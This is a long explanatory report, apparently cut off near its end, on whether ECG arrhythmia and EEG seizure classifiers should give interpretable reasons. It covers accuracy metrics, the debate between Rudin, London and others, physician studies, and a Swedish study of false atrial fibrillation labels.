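# Interpretable outputs for ECG arrhythmia and EEG seizure classifiers: why physicians ask for them, and what the evidence shows

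## How ECGs and EEGs are read, and what a classifier reports

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, and an electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Physicians use ECGs to diagnose arrhythmias, which are disorders of the heart's rhythm, and EEGs to diagnose seizures and epilepsy. Software can now read both. Given the ECG of a patient with an irregular pulse, one program might print "atrial fibrillation, 97%". Another might print the same line and add "irregular beats, no P waves found". The longer printout is an interpretable output because it includes the features of the signal that led to the diagnosis. The physician can then look at the tracing to see whether the P waves are missing. With only the label, the physician has to read the whole ECG to check the diagnosis.

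### The waves of a heartbeat

Every normal heartbeat produces the same sequence of waves on an ECG, as described in *An Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Electrocardiograms for the Clinical Diagnosis*. The sequence starts with the P wave, a low bump that marks the electrical activation of the atria, the heart's two upper chambers. The QRS complex is the tall, narrow spike that follows when the ventricles, the two lower chambers, activate. The T wave marks the recovery of the ventricles. Two intervals matter for rhythm. The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex and shows how long the impulse takes to travel from the atria to the ventricles. The RR interval runs from one QRS peak to the next and gives the length of one heartbeat.

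A standard ECG records the heart's electrical activity for ten seconds in twelve leads, each showing it from a different direction. Six leads come from electrodes on the limbs and six, named V1 to V6, from electrodes on the chest. Readers look for the P wave in several leads because it may be almost flat in one and clear in another.

Physicians read ECGs in a fixed order. Unbound Medicine's *Basic Electrocardiography* teaches them to identify the rhythm from the rate, width and regularity of the QRS complexes before examining the shapes of the waves.

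Diagnosing atrial fibrillation requires checking both the spacing of the beats and the P waves. In this arrhythmia the atria activate without coordination and no longer contract effectively, which raises the risk of stroke. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC, 2024) gives two ECG signs in its guidelines, the absence of discernible, regular P waves and RR intervals that follow no pattern. Irregular spacing alone is not enough, because in many healthy young people the heart speeds up and slows down with breathing while a P wave still precedes every beat. A reader who sees uneven beats therefore looks for a P wave before each QRS complex. Small P waves, or electrical noise that hides them, can mislead both people and programs. The ESC recommends confirming the diagnosis by ECG before starting treatment. In screening programmes, it recommends that a physician review the tracing before the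 diagnosis is considered definite.

### What an EEG reader looks for

An EEG shows a dozen or more simultaneous traces, one for each electrode or pair of electrodes, with no repeating beat that a reader could compare with a template. The normal pattern changes with age, during sleep and when the eyes open. A routine recording lasts 20 to 60 minutes. Technicians place the electrodes by an international convention, the 10–20 system, so that each label refers to the same spot on every head.

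Readers look for sharp waveforms that stand out from this background. An epileptiform discharge is a brief sharp waveform associated with epilepsy, but harmless waveforms can resemble it. This report covers the criteria for telling them apart alongside the cases of misreading. Readers also check where a waveform appears. Activity from the brain normally appears at several neighbouring electrodes and fades with distance, whereas a spike at a single electrode may just be a loose contact. Blinks produce such large deflections at the forehead that one research team removed both forehead electrodes from its data.

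To identify a seizure on an EEG, the reader looks for a rhythmic pattern that changes over time. A typical seizure begins as a repetitive pattern in one region or over the whole head at once. Over seconds or minutes, the waves slow down or speed up, grow, change shape, spread to other electrodes, and stop. Chewing or a tremor can also produce a rhythmic trace, but it usually lacks this progression. A single snapshot is therefore poor evidence of a seizure, and a reader will scroll back to find where the pattern began.

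*Computer-assisted analysis of routine EEG to identify hidden biomarkers of epilepsy* (Lemoine, Neves Briard and colleagues, 2023) reports that epileptiform discharges on a routine EEG after a first unprovoked seizure double the risk of further seizures and generally justify medication. But these discharges are hard to find, and an earlier review of studies cited in the paper put the sensitivity of a routine EEG after a first seizure in adults, meaning the share of true cases that it finds, at only 17%. The paper also notes that specialists with fellowship training in reading EEGs agree only moderately about which waveforms qualify. A program trained on their readings therefore learns from inconsistent labels.

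### From a signal to a score, and from a score to a label

A classifier is a program that assigns a recording, or a stretch of it, to a category such as "atrial fibrillation" or "seizure". Its input is a series of voltage measurements taken at regular intervals, often 500 times a second for an ECG, so ten seconds of one lead become 5,000 numbers. Engineers usually clean these numbers before passing them to the classifier. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz (2026), in *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, list the usual steps: filters remove the slow drift caused by breathing and the hum of the power line, resampling brings recordings from different machines to one rate, and the program cuts long recordings into windows, commonly of ten seconds.

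Older programs then apply rules that people wrote. They find the waves, measure the intervals, and compare the measurements with fixed limits. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* gives the simplest example: if the PR interval exceeds 200 milliseconds, the machine reports first-degree heart block, a delay between the atria and the ventricles. People choose these limits, and GE Healthcare's *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Physician's Guide* (2019) sets this one at 210 milliseconds for adults. A PR interval of 205 milliseconds is therefore reported as heart block under the first rule but not the second, and a reader can see why by comparing the two documents.

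A neural network has no such list. It passes the numbers through many layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights and adds up the results, and the last layer produces a score between 0 and 1. During training, an algorithm compares the score with the correct answer for many thousands of recordings and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The resulting criteria are spread across all the weights and are not written down anywhere. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* credits such networks with finding subtle patterns across several leads that clinicians do not readily see. Having its criteria spread across the weights also makes the network a black box, a model whose users cannot follow how it gets from signal to diagnosis.

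In an intermediate kind of program, people choose the measurements and a statistical method learns how to weigh them. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz describe these models as easier to interpret than neural networks and needing less data, but limited to the measurements that engineers thought to include.

*Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) describes neural networks trained on 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients at the University Medical Center Utrecht, with a separate network for each of nine diagnoses, including atrial fibrillation. Each network had 22 layers that slide small filters along the signal. The input covered eight leads, since the other four can be calculated from two of the limb leads. For each lead, the networks received the median beat instead of the full ten-second recording. The recorder's software computes this representative cycle by aligning the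 beats and combining them, which removes noise but also removes the variation from beat to beat, one of the two signs a cardiologist uses to identify atrial fibrillation. The networks for all nine diagnoses still separated cases from non-cases very well.

In Utrecht, the answers treated as correct came from the 12SL program, the rule-based software in GE's guide, except where a physician had corrected them. The networks therefore learned in part to reproduce the output of an older program. More often the standard is a cardiologist's reading, as in 171 of the 177 studies that *Artificial intelligence for electrocardiographic diagnosis of perioperative myocardial ischaemia* covers. These readings also need conventions. For *R-R Interval Histogram-Based Deep Learning for 3-Class Atrial Fibrillation Screening*, a cardiologist marked every ten-second interval of long recordings as atrial fibrillation,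 not atrial fibrillation, or noise. The cardiologist chose atrial fibrillation when the arrhythmia filled more than half of the interval, so a four-second burst inside one interval would count as "not atrial fibrillation".

In the last step, the program reports the diagnosis if the score is at or above a set threshold. The "97%" on a printout is usually this score. Developers must check the scores against how often patients actually have the arrhythmia, and adjust them to match, before "97%" means that 97 of 100 such patients have it. Without that adjustment, many networks are overconfident.

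### Measuring accuracy

Suppose that a classifier scores ten ECGs. Four patients have atrial fibrillation, and their scores are 0.97, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.35. Six do not have it, and theirs are 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The results depend on the threshold:

| Threshold | True cases found | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
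| 0.5 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 75% | 83% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 100% | 67% | 67% |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test finds. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test correctly classifies as negative. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, which a physician can use to judge how far to trust a positive result. Lowering the threshold for a positive result finds more cases but also raises more false alarms.

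Arends and colleagues chose the thresholds that maximised Youden's *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. In the example, *J* is 0.50, 0.58 and 0.67 for the three thresholds, so this method would select 0.3. *J* weights sensitivity and specificity equally, so a clinic that fears strokes more than unnecessary treatment, or the reverse, has reason to choose a different threshold.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) describes the scores before anyone sets a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random true case above a random non-case. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ten ECGs form 24 pairs of one case and one non-case, and the case has the higher score in 21 of them. In the other three, the case scored 0.60 is below the non-case scored 0.70, and the case scored 0.35 is below the non-cases scored 0.70 and 0.40. The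 AUROC is therefore 21/24, or 0.875. All nine diagnoses in the Utrecht study had a mean AUROC above 0.95.

A classifier with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms. If the program in the earlier example read the ECGs of 60 people without atrial fibrillation instead of six, with scores in the same proportions, its sensitivity at the 0.3 threshold would stay at 100% and its AUROC at 0.875. But there would be 20 false alarms for 4 true ones, and the positive predictive value would fall from 67% to 17%. When a condition is rare, most positive results from a decent test can be false, which leaves physicians with more errors to catch.

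### An opaque model and an opaque output

The rules in a rule-based program are transparent, but the output the physician receives may not be. *Artificial intelligence for electrocardiographic diagnosis of perioperative myocardial ischaemia* calls rule-based algorithms highly interpretable, with logic that is easy to audit, and people often contrast them with neural networks, which they describe as opaque.

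GE's 12SL program, on the market since 1980, shows the difference. Its published guide runs to more than 300 pages of measurements and criteria. To name the rhythm, the program checks in order for artificial pacing, atrial flutter, ectopic atrial rhythm, sinus rhythm (the normal kind) and junctional rhythm. It tests for atrial fibrillation only if none of these fits. That diagnosis requires either disorganised RR intervals (a range of more than 15% of their average) with no regular atrial rhythm detected, or a measured atrial rate above 400 a minute.

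An ECG might have a shortest RR interval of 620 milliseconds, a longest of 1,050 and an average of 830. The range is 430 milliseconds, or 52% of the average, which is far above the limit. If the program finds normal P waves firmly tied to the beats, and no premature beats, it reports sinus rhythm "with marked sinus arrhythmia", the wording it uses for any range of 40% or more. If it finds no regular atrial activity and no order in the intervals, it reports atrial fibrillation. The P waves distinguish an often harmless variation from an arrhythmia that can lead to a stroke. But for atrial fibrillation, the program can report only the diagnosis and whether the ventricles are beating fast or slowly. It can't report that it found no P waves, or which of its two conditions the ECG met.

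For another rhythm, the same program's printout includes the reasons for the diagnosis. When the impulse seems to start near the junction of the atria and the ventricles, and a P wave is still visible before the QRS complex, the printout reads "Unusual P axis and short PR, probable junctional rhythm". A physician can measure the PR interval and agree or disagree. One diagnosis comes with reasons and the other doesn't because the designers worded the statements that way, not because of the underlying technology.

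When a program uses explicit rules but its printout omits them, the manufacturer can add a line of text without changing the algorithm. A neural network has no such rules to print. Its developers must either build a model that is interpretable by design, so that the explanation it shows is its actual computation, or add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision and which may misdescribe how the decision was made.

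Physicians also cannot always check a known rule by eye. Lemoine and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of programs that diagnose epilepsy from EEGs without relying on epileptiform discharges or seizures. Many used measures such as the signal's predictability or the statistical connection between electrodes. The formulas are public, but a neurologist cannot look at a trace and confirm that its predictability is low. Reported accuracies ranged from 64% to 100%, the risk of bias was high or unclear in every study, and none of these markers had entered clinical practice.

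### Six levels of explanation

Arends and colleagues propose a six-level scale, from 0 to 5, for how much explanation ECG software includes in its printouts. Their examples are all from ECGs. The EEG examples in the last column are not theirs and apply the idea only to the first four levels.

| Level | What the program provides | ECG example | EEG example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No explainability | A prediction alone | "Atrial fibrillation: 97%" | "Seizure: 94%" |
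| 1. Localization | The part of the recording that mattered | A heatmap over the P-wave region in lead V1 | A heatmap over eight seconds at the left temporal electrodes |
| 2. Feature modulation | How a change in the signal would change the prediction | Shortening the PR interval raises the confidence in sinus rhythm | Blunting a sharp peak lowers the score for an epileptiform discharge |
| 3. Named features | A clinical term for the important part | ST-segment elevation in lead V2 | Rhythmic waves at the left temporal electrodes, slowing from seven to four a second |
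| 4. Causal reasoning | Why the feature supports the diagnosis | ST elevation in the inferior leads, with opposite changes elsewhere, suggests a heart attack | |
| 5. Expert-level explanation | Features combined with the patient's history, the literature and the likely course | Reduced blood supply is likely, given the ST elevation and the history; without treatment, Q waves will probably appear | |

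The ST segment, the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave, can rise when part of the heart muscle gets too little blood.

Most explanations of neural networks for ECGs are at level 1. They are attribution maps, or heatmaps, which score each point of the signal by its importance to the prediction. The same authors tested these maps. Even an accurate heatmap gives the physician little information. Arends and colleagues point out that colour over the T wave could refer to its height, its shape or the length of the interval that it ends. Atrial fibrillation makes this worse because its sign is a missing wave. The map would highlight a stretch of nearly flat line, and the physician would have to guess that the wave's absence was what mattered.

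Level 2 requires a counterfactual explanation, an altered version of the signal that shows what would have changed the prediction. Arends and colleagues see counterfactual methods as one way to reach levels 2 and 3, and models that compare a new ECG with prototypes, which are stored real recordings, as another. At level 3, the physician gets a statement about the tracing that is either true or false, such as "No P waves found" or the 12SL program's "short PR". The 12SL program, which has no neural network, can therefore reach a level that most heatmaps do not.

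The scale was proposed in a discussion of results and was not tested on physicians. It ranks explanations by how much information they give, not by whether they are faithful, meaning that they match what the model computed. A program could print a fluent paragraph at level 5 that was unrelated to its computation. For example, if the Utrecht network for atrial fibrillation printed "irregular beats, no P waves found" under its label, the sentence would be at level 3 and might be true of the patient. As an account of the network, it would be at least half wrong, because the network received one averaged beat and could not compare the spacing of several beats.

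## The argument that physicians need the reasons, and the arguments against it

The argument for requiring interpretable outputs from every ECG and EEG classifier usually runs like this:

1. Classifiers make errors.
2. Some of these errors harm patients.
3. The physician is the last person who can catch an error before it affects the patient, and answers for the decision.
4. A bare label gives the physician nothing to check.
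5. The output must therefore show the features of the signal that led to the diagnosis.

### Which steps are facts and which are judgements

Few people dispute the empirical claims that classifiers make errors and that patients suffer for it. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz cite a 2025 study in which 39% of automatic ECG readings were wrong. That figure includes errors about the heart's blood supply and chamber size, so the rate for arrhythmias alone may differ. They add that missed diagnoses delay treatment, while false ones cause anxiety, repeat tests and unnecessary costs.

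Neural networks make mistakes too, sometimes far more often than their first results suggest. Beck and John (2025), in *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia detection from electrocardiograms*, trained a network to sort single heartbeats into six classes. Its validation accuracy was 98.3% on the MIT-BIH database, a standard collection of 48 half-hour recordings, but fell to 73.5% when they added recordings from a second collection. Only 23% of the beats it then labelled as atrial premature beats, which start too early in the atria, were labelled correctly.

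The claim that the physician is the last check is partly factual, because it depends on whether physicians read the tracing before they act. It is also a moral and legal claim about who should bear responsibility and who is liable. And it assumes that a physician's review removes more errors than it adds. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a reason to doubt this in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, writing that professionals routinely overestimate their own judgement in diagnosis and prediction and undervalue statistical methods. A review could add more errors than it removes if, for example, a program mislabeled five of 100 ECGs and a physician who reviewed them all corrected three of those errors but changed four correct labels to wrong ones, leaving six wrong.

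A physician given only a label can still check it against the recording. A cardiologist, for example, can look for P waves on a ten-second ECG without a prompt. Checking is harder when a 24-hour EEG is labeled "seizure" with no time attached, because the neurologist has to search the whole day. *Clinician's guide to trustworthy and responsible artificial intelligence in cardiovascular imaging* makes a similar distinction for heart scans. If a program traces the outline of a structure, a physician can see whether the outline fits without understanding the network. For a diagnosis, the guide calls for a high level of intelligibility and expects clinicians who do not understand the result to rely on their own expertise.

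Some findings have no features that a physician could check. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* describes a 2019 network that detects a weakly pumping left ventricle from the ECG with a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 85.7%. No human reader can extract this from the tracing, so the physician checks the result with an ultrasound scan of the heart. In EAGLE, a randomised trial in primary care, clinicians who received results of this kind diagnosed more patients with weak pumping within 90 days. It is uncertain whether those patients fared better. Other networks estimate the risk of atrial fibrillation from an ECG with a normal rhythm, which physicians check with longer monitoring. Requiring such tools to name visible features would rule them out or push their makers to invent reasons.

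The "must" in the conclusion is a value judgement, because it requires weighing the benefit of seeing the features against any loss of accuracy and any extra money or time required. The conclusion also depends on two unstated factual assumptions: that the displayed features are the ones the model used, and that physicians make better decisions when they see them.

### Rudin: the explanation should be the model

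Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to explaining black boxes at all when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that a separate explanation must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the black box, people could use the explanation and discard the black box. If the explanation matches in 90% of cases, a physician reading one ECG cannot tell whether that ECG is among the other 10%, and so has no firm reason to trust either the explanation or the diagnosis.

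An explanation can predict every label a model gives and still name the wrong features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate how likely a person is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that approximated COMPAS's scores and included race, then concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. Similarly, an ECG explanation based on irregular beats could predict the labels of the Utrecht atrial fibrillation network well, even though that network received only one averaged beat and so could not have compared the timing between beats.

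Rudin also objects that heatmaps leave out too much. For one photograph of a dog, the heatmap for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the heatmap for "transverse flute". On an ECG, colour over a wide QRS complex would fit a premature ventricular beat just as well as a bundle branch block, in which the electrical signal is delayed in reaching one ventricle.

The claim that every separate explanation must be wrong applies best to explanations that imitate the whole model. A heatmap is a partial summary, which can be accurate. But Rudin's other two objections still apply, because a heatmap can highlight the wrong part of the recording, or the right part without showing what matters there.

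Rudin's alternative is to constrain the model from the start. For data that consist of meaningful measurements, she describes algorithms that search for the set of rules with the lowest value of

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

If the developer sets λ to 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule removes at least one error per 100 training cases. An ECG program could work this way with PR and RR intervals, but not with the raw signal, because a single voltage out of 5,000 means nothing by itself. Rudin says much the same about the pixels of an image. For images, she recommends networks that compare parts of a new picture with prototypes from the training pictures. The network adds up the weighted similarities to reach its label, so the comparisons it displays are the ones it used to choose the label.

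Rudin rejects the assumption, common among developers, that such constraints must reduce accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team improved the predictions much more by reading the models and using them to find errors in the data. She also argues that many different models usually fit a finite dataset about equally well, and that a large enough set of good models probably includes one that people can understand.

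This last argument is a conjecture, and it gives no method for finding the model. Rudin concedes that the search can be computationally hard and needs people who know the field. Her main examples come from criminal justice, credit scoring and photographs, so they don't show how much accuracy an interpretable ECG or EEG model would lose. Both of her policy proposals would still let a hospital use an opaque ECG network if no interpretable model performed as well. The stronger one would forbid a black box only where an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

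### Keeping the network and explaining it afterwards

Like Rudin, Beck and John object that arrhythmia networks give physicians a label and a confidence score but no justification. They keep the network and add a post-hoc explanation using SHAP, a family of methods that estimates how much each point of the signal contributed to the score. In principle, SHAP calculates how much the score changes when a point is added to each possible combination of the other points. That would take far too long for a real signal, so the four versions they tried use different approximations.

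The four versions produced different maps of the same heartbeat. Two had abrupt jumps that the researchers thought would confuse users. The two smoother ones highlighted the pacemaker's spike in a paced beat and the wide QRS complex in a left bundle branch block, as a cardiologist would. For atrial premature beats, the maps did not consistently match what a human reader looks for. They also varied between beats of the same class, even when the network had labelled them correctly.

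Beck and John judged these maps by whether they agreed with human understanding. This tests plausibility, not faithfulness. A map that highlights the QRS complex looks right to a cardiologist whether or not the network relied on that complex. If a network had learned to use electrical noise, a faithful map would look wrong, and that would be useful to know. The promise that developers can keep their best network also did not fully hold in this study. Beck and John removed the layers that carried information across time, because some explanation methods work poorly with them, and performance fell by about 1–2% from that of the published design they started with.

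Other supporters stress how explanations could help individual patients. *Unbox the black-box for the medical explainable AI* recommends SHAP and LIME as aids to individual diagnosis. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one case, but the paper warns that even this simpler model may be too complicated or abstract for people to understand. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* favours explanations that name the most influential features and the values that would have changed the result, since a physician could then decide whether to agree with the reasoning.

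In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) respond to Rudin's worry about unfaithful explanations. They point out that every technology fails in some way, that users can still benefit if they know the failures and how to counter them, and that researchers are working on ways to estimate how uncertain an explanation is. But they also say that developers should prefer a simple, transparent model whenever possible.

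Their answer works only if physicians can recognise a failure when it happens. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* points out that background noise or a slight movement of an electrode can shift a heatmap drastically without changing the diagnosis. The physician would see only one map and could not tell from it that a slightly noisier recording of the same heart would have produced a different one.

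### Tested accuracy as the better safeguard

In 2019 London compared opaque programs with drugs. Physicians prescribed aspirin for pain for almost a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is yet sure why lithium stabilises mood, but trials showed that both drugs helped. Convincing but false explanations have also misled physicians. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until trials showed otherwise. London argues that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, patients are safer with the more accurate program than with the one that people can understand. He wants developers to test each program on several datasets and in trials against usual care, hospitals to use it only for the tasks it was tested on, and someone to keep auditing it.

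Cinà and colleagues reply that medicine demands different levels of understanding for different tools. For example, only trained specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because it can fail in ways the operator has to control. They also see no reason to be content with ignorance about drugs. Diagnoses also differ from drugs in that a cardiologist can see whether an ECG has P waves, whereas nobody can tell by looking at a lithium tablet whether it will help a particular patient. The comparison with drugs is therefore weakest for arrhythmias that are visible on the tracing, and strongest for findings that no one can see there, such as a weak ventricle.

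In the same reply, Cinà and colleagues argue that developers don't have to choose between testing and explanation. An explanation might make a trial unnecessary by revealing early that a model is implausible. Rudin describes a network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" on the image, which indicated the type of equipment and had nothing to do with the lungs. London could accept this use of explanations. He objects to giving up accuracy for them, or treating them as evidence that a program works.

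According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) also separate these uses, arguing that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour but not decide about an individual patient. They say users too often cannot tell whether a particular explanation is sensible, and rely on intuition instead. For example, if a heatmap highlights a kidney, the viewer assumes that the network recognised a kidney. In an interview for the University of Toronto's *Making AI more explainable in health care*, Marzyeh Ghassemi says that explainable AI may make matters worse, since her research suggests that people trust it more even though it is less accurate. HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* reports a related argument by Babic and colleagues, who use "ersatz understanding" to mean the false impression that a rationale composed after the decision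 has made the black box clearer.

Cinà and colleagues think that this criticism applies mainly to images. An entry in a patient's record, such as blood glucose, has a clear meaning, and a physician can judge whether it is a sensible reason. Whether the criticism applies to ECGs and EEGs depends on the output. A coloured stretch of signal is as ambiguous as the highlighted kidney, but "PR interval 240 milliseconds" is as clear as a glucose level.

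A trial measures average performance, but a physician has to decide about one patient, and this is the most serious problem for those who rely on testing. Suppose that a network is right for 97% of 900 patients with narrow QRS complexes, but for only 77% of 100 patients with wide ones. Its overall accuracy is 95%, which greatly overstates its accuracy for the smaller group. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* cites a European study that found real differences of this kind, in which a network that detects weak pumping of the heart performed less well in patients with fast heart rates, atrial fibrillation or wide QRS complexes.

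Developers can publish the accuracy for each such group without explaining anything, but they can't do so for a recording that is unusual in a way nobody foresaw, such as one with a rare combination of a heart defect and a badly placed electrode. An explanation might help with that recording. If the printed reason is "no P waves found" and the physician can see P waves, the physician has reason to doubt the diagnosis. But this works only if the printed reason is faithful and the physician actually compares it with the tracing. An unfaithful reason could lead the physician to reject a correct diagnosis or accept a false one.

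### What physicians say they want

*An Explainable AI Application (AF’fective) to Support Monitoring of Patients (2025)* describes interviews and design sessions with 23 physicians in Kyoto, most of them cardiologists. The team was building a program to estimate the risk that atrial fibrillation would return after catheter ablation, a procedure that destroys small areas of heart tissue to stop the arrhythmia. Their clinical partners had strongly resisted an earlier model that gave predictions without reasons.

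The first prototype highlighted the important parts of the ECG. Physicians said the highlights did not help them interpret the tracing, so the team replaced them with seven standard findings, such as whether the longest P wave exceeds 125 milliseconds. The neural network could not work with these findings, so the team replaced it with a statistical model that could. In effect, the physicians' wish for readable reasons led the developers away from explaining a network and some way towards Rudin's approach.

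Seven cardiologists then tried the finished program with the data of 11 patients. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, they rated its usefulness at 4.22 and their intention to use it at 4.77. They rated the reliability of its information at 3.38 out of 5. Nobody had told them how accurate it was. The model had an AUROC of 0.72, a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 58%. Its developers had trained it on 502 patients, 66 of whom developed atrial fibrillation. If those rates held for all 502, the model would give about 55 correct warnings and 183 false ones. The researchers took the reliability rating as a sign that explanations encourage adoption. The rating is also what one would expect from Ghassemi's warning, since the cardiologists had no way of knowing the model's errors.

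In the interviews, the cardiologists read too much into the explanation. They took each of the seven findings as something to treat, and one asked "what should I do" with each of them. But a long P wave contributes to the risk score without necessarily causing the arrhythmia, so correcting it might not lower the patient's risk. The researchers cautioned against this reading.

Beck and John showed five clinicians a sample heatmap and a sample counterfactual explanation, which set the patient's ECG beside a version altered to look normal and an average ECG with the arrhythmia. All five preferred the heatmap because it clearly marked the relevant part of the signal. Physicians who worked with real heatmaps in *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* were less satisfied. They could not name any clinically meaningful waveform that the model consistently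 reacted to, and they found it hard to understand how the heatmaps were produced. The model inferred a patient's sex from the ECG, which physicians do not know how to do, so this was a harder test than an arrhythmia would be. Still, physicians who like a sample heatmap may get little from real ones.

These physicians were all judging ECG software, and neurologists might ask for something else, perhaps the time and electrodes at which a seizure began. The samples are also small, and none of the three studies measured whether explanations led to more correct diagnoses. Physicians' preferences matter because a program can't help patients if physicians refuse to use it, but preferences are poor evidence of benefit. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias*, a July 2026 review, reports that regulators increasingly want trials showing that clinicians are more accurate with explanations.

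### The facts on which the dispute turns

Much of the disagreement would narrow if researchers could answer five questions for a given task:

- How often do physicians miss a wrong label when they have the recording but no reasons? If they rarely miss one, a list of features can add little safety.
- Does an unexplained network make fewer errors than the people who now read the recordings? If so, withholding it until someone can explain it also harms patients.
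- How much accuracy does a model lose when its developers make it interpretable by design? If the loss is close to zero, London's objection to interpretable models mostly disappears, and Rudin's stricter rule would exclude the black box.
- Do post-hoc explanations match what the network computed? If they don't, the physician is checking a diagnosis against reasons that had no part in it.
- Do physicians who see the features correct more wrong labels, without also rejecting more correct ones? The requirement to show features depends most directly on this answer, and it could differ between a cardiologist and a general practitioner, or between a named finding and a heatmap.

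## False atrial fibrillation readings in Swedish primary care

Records from primary care in southern Sweden show how often physicians correct a wrong label when they can check it against the whole ECG. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) covered all 31 primary health care centres in Region Kronoberg, which serve about 200,000 people. Between January and June 2016, the centres recorded 15,799 ECGs from 13,011 patients. The program built into the ECG machines suggested atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter for 988 of these patients. In atrial flutter, the atria beat very fast but regularly, which produces sawtooth waves on the ECG. Patients with either arrhythmia may need anticoagulants, which lower the risk of stroke by making the blood less likely to clot.

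Two experienced readers reassessed one ECG from each of the 988 patients. A third, who specialises in procedures for atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter, also assessed the ECGs with an incorrect diagnosis. They agreed that 89 patients (9%) had neither arrhythmia. The label "atrial flutter" was wrong for 27 of 80 patients (34%), compared with 62 of 908 (7%) for "atrial fibrillation".

### From the label to the treatment

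The researchers then went through the medical records of the patients with wrong labels. For 77 of the 89, they found the primary care physician's own reading of the ECG. The physicians had corrected the label in 41 cases and accepted it in 36 (47%).

Twelve patients started anticoagulants for an arrhythmia they did not have. One patient received a beta blocker and one digoxin, both of which slow the heart. Physicians referred one patient for cardioversion, a procedure to restore a normal rhythm, and ten to an emergency department. Others had ultrasound scans of the heart or longer ECG monitoring. Only 3% of the patients with wrong labels had come to the clinic with palpitations, and about half had come for a routine visit, so for most of them the reason for the visit gave little cause to suspect an arrhythmia.

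Lindow and colleagues found no major bleeding among the twelve patients on anticoagulants, but this is weak evidence that the errors were harmless. They cite a rate of 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds per 100 patients per year, so twelve patients treated for a full year would have between 0.3 and 0.5 on average, and most groups of that size would have none. These patients took that risk without the reduction in strokes that patients with atrial fibrillation can expect. Five of the twelve later received the correct diagnosis, either at follow-up or from the regional service that supervises anticoagulant treatment.

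In nine cases the physician asked a cardiologist to read the ECG, and the diagnosis was corrected every time. If those nine are among the 41 corrections, the physicians who read the ECG without help corrected 32 of 68 wrong labels, slightly less than half.

The study was retrospective, relied on what physicians had written down, and covered only one program in one region. Its 89 errors are too few to estimate rare harms such as bleeding. The researchers looked up records only for patients with wrong labels, so they could not count the correct labels that physicians rejected. If physicians had rejected 5% of the 899 correct labels, they would have made about 45 new errors, more than the 41 they are known to have corrected.

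### What the tracings showed

Premature beats were the most common source of false atrial fibrillation labels, present in 43 of the 62 cases. In most of these, they came from the atria. A pause usually follows a premature beat, so the beats become as unevenly spaced as in atrial fibrillation, but the P waves are still there. In one of the published ECGs, a few premature beats make the rhythm irregular, but small P waves precede most QRS complexes and are clearest in lead V1. Another shows a slow normal rhythm with a very long PR interval and one premature beat from the ventricles.

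Six more of the 62 patients had second-degree heart block, in which some impulses from the atria fail to reach the ventricles. The beats are uneven because some are missing, but the P waves continue. Five had sinus arrhythmia, which also leaves the P waves in place.

The false flutter labels had different causes. Twelve of the 27 patients had a regular normal rhythm, and nine had another fast rhythm that starts above the ventricles. In one published example, the program had mistaken electrical interference from a moving leg for flutter waves. The waves are absent from lead I, as would be expected if the leg had produced them, because that lead measures the voltage between the two arms and does not use the leg electrode. But Stump, Brügger and Badertscher (2026), in *Do We Still Need Conventional Holter ECGs*, note that real flutter waves are often small in lead I, so a careful reader would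 also look there for ordinary P waves.

These signs are easier to see once pointed out. Lindow and colleagues say that several of the false labels were hard to detect, and that nobody can expect deep ECG skills from physicians who have to know a little about every field of medicine.

### A rule-based program with optional reasons

The program used in Kronoberg came from the University of Glasgow and, at least in its published form, used fixed rules rather than a neural network to detect atrial fibrillation. In *The University of Glasgow (Uni-G) ECG Analysis Program* (2005), Macfarlane, Devine and Clark reported that they had tried neural networks for this task and found fixed rules equally acceptable. The program checked for the rhythm in lead II, V1 and a limb lead, usually the one with the largest P waves. If the 2016 version still used these leads, it processed the P waves in V1 of the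 mislabelled ECG but failed to detect them.

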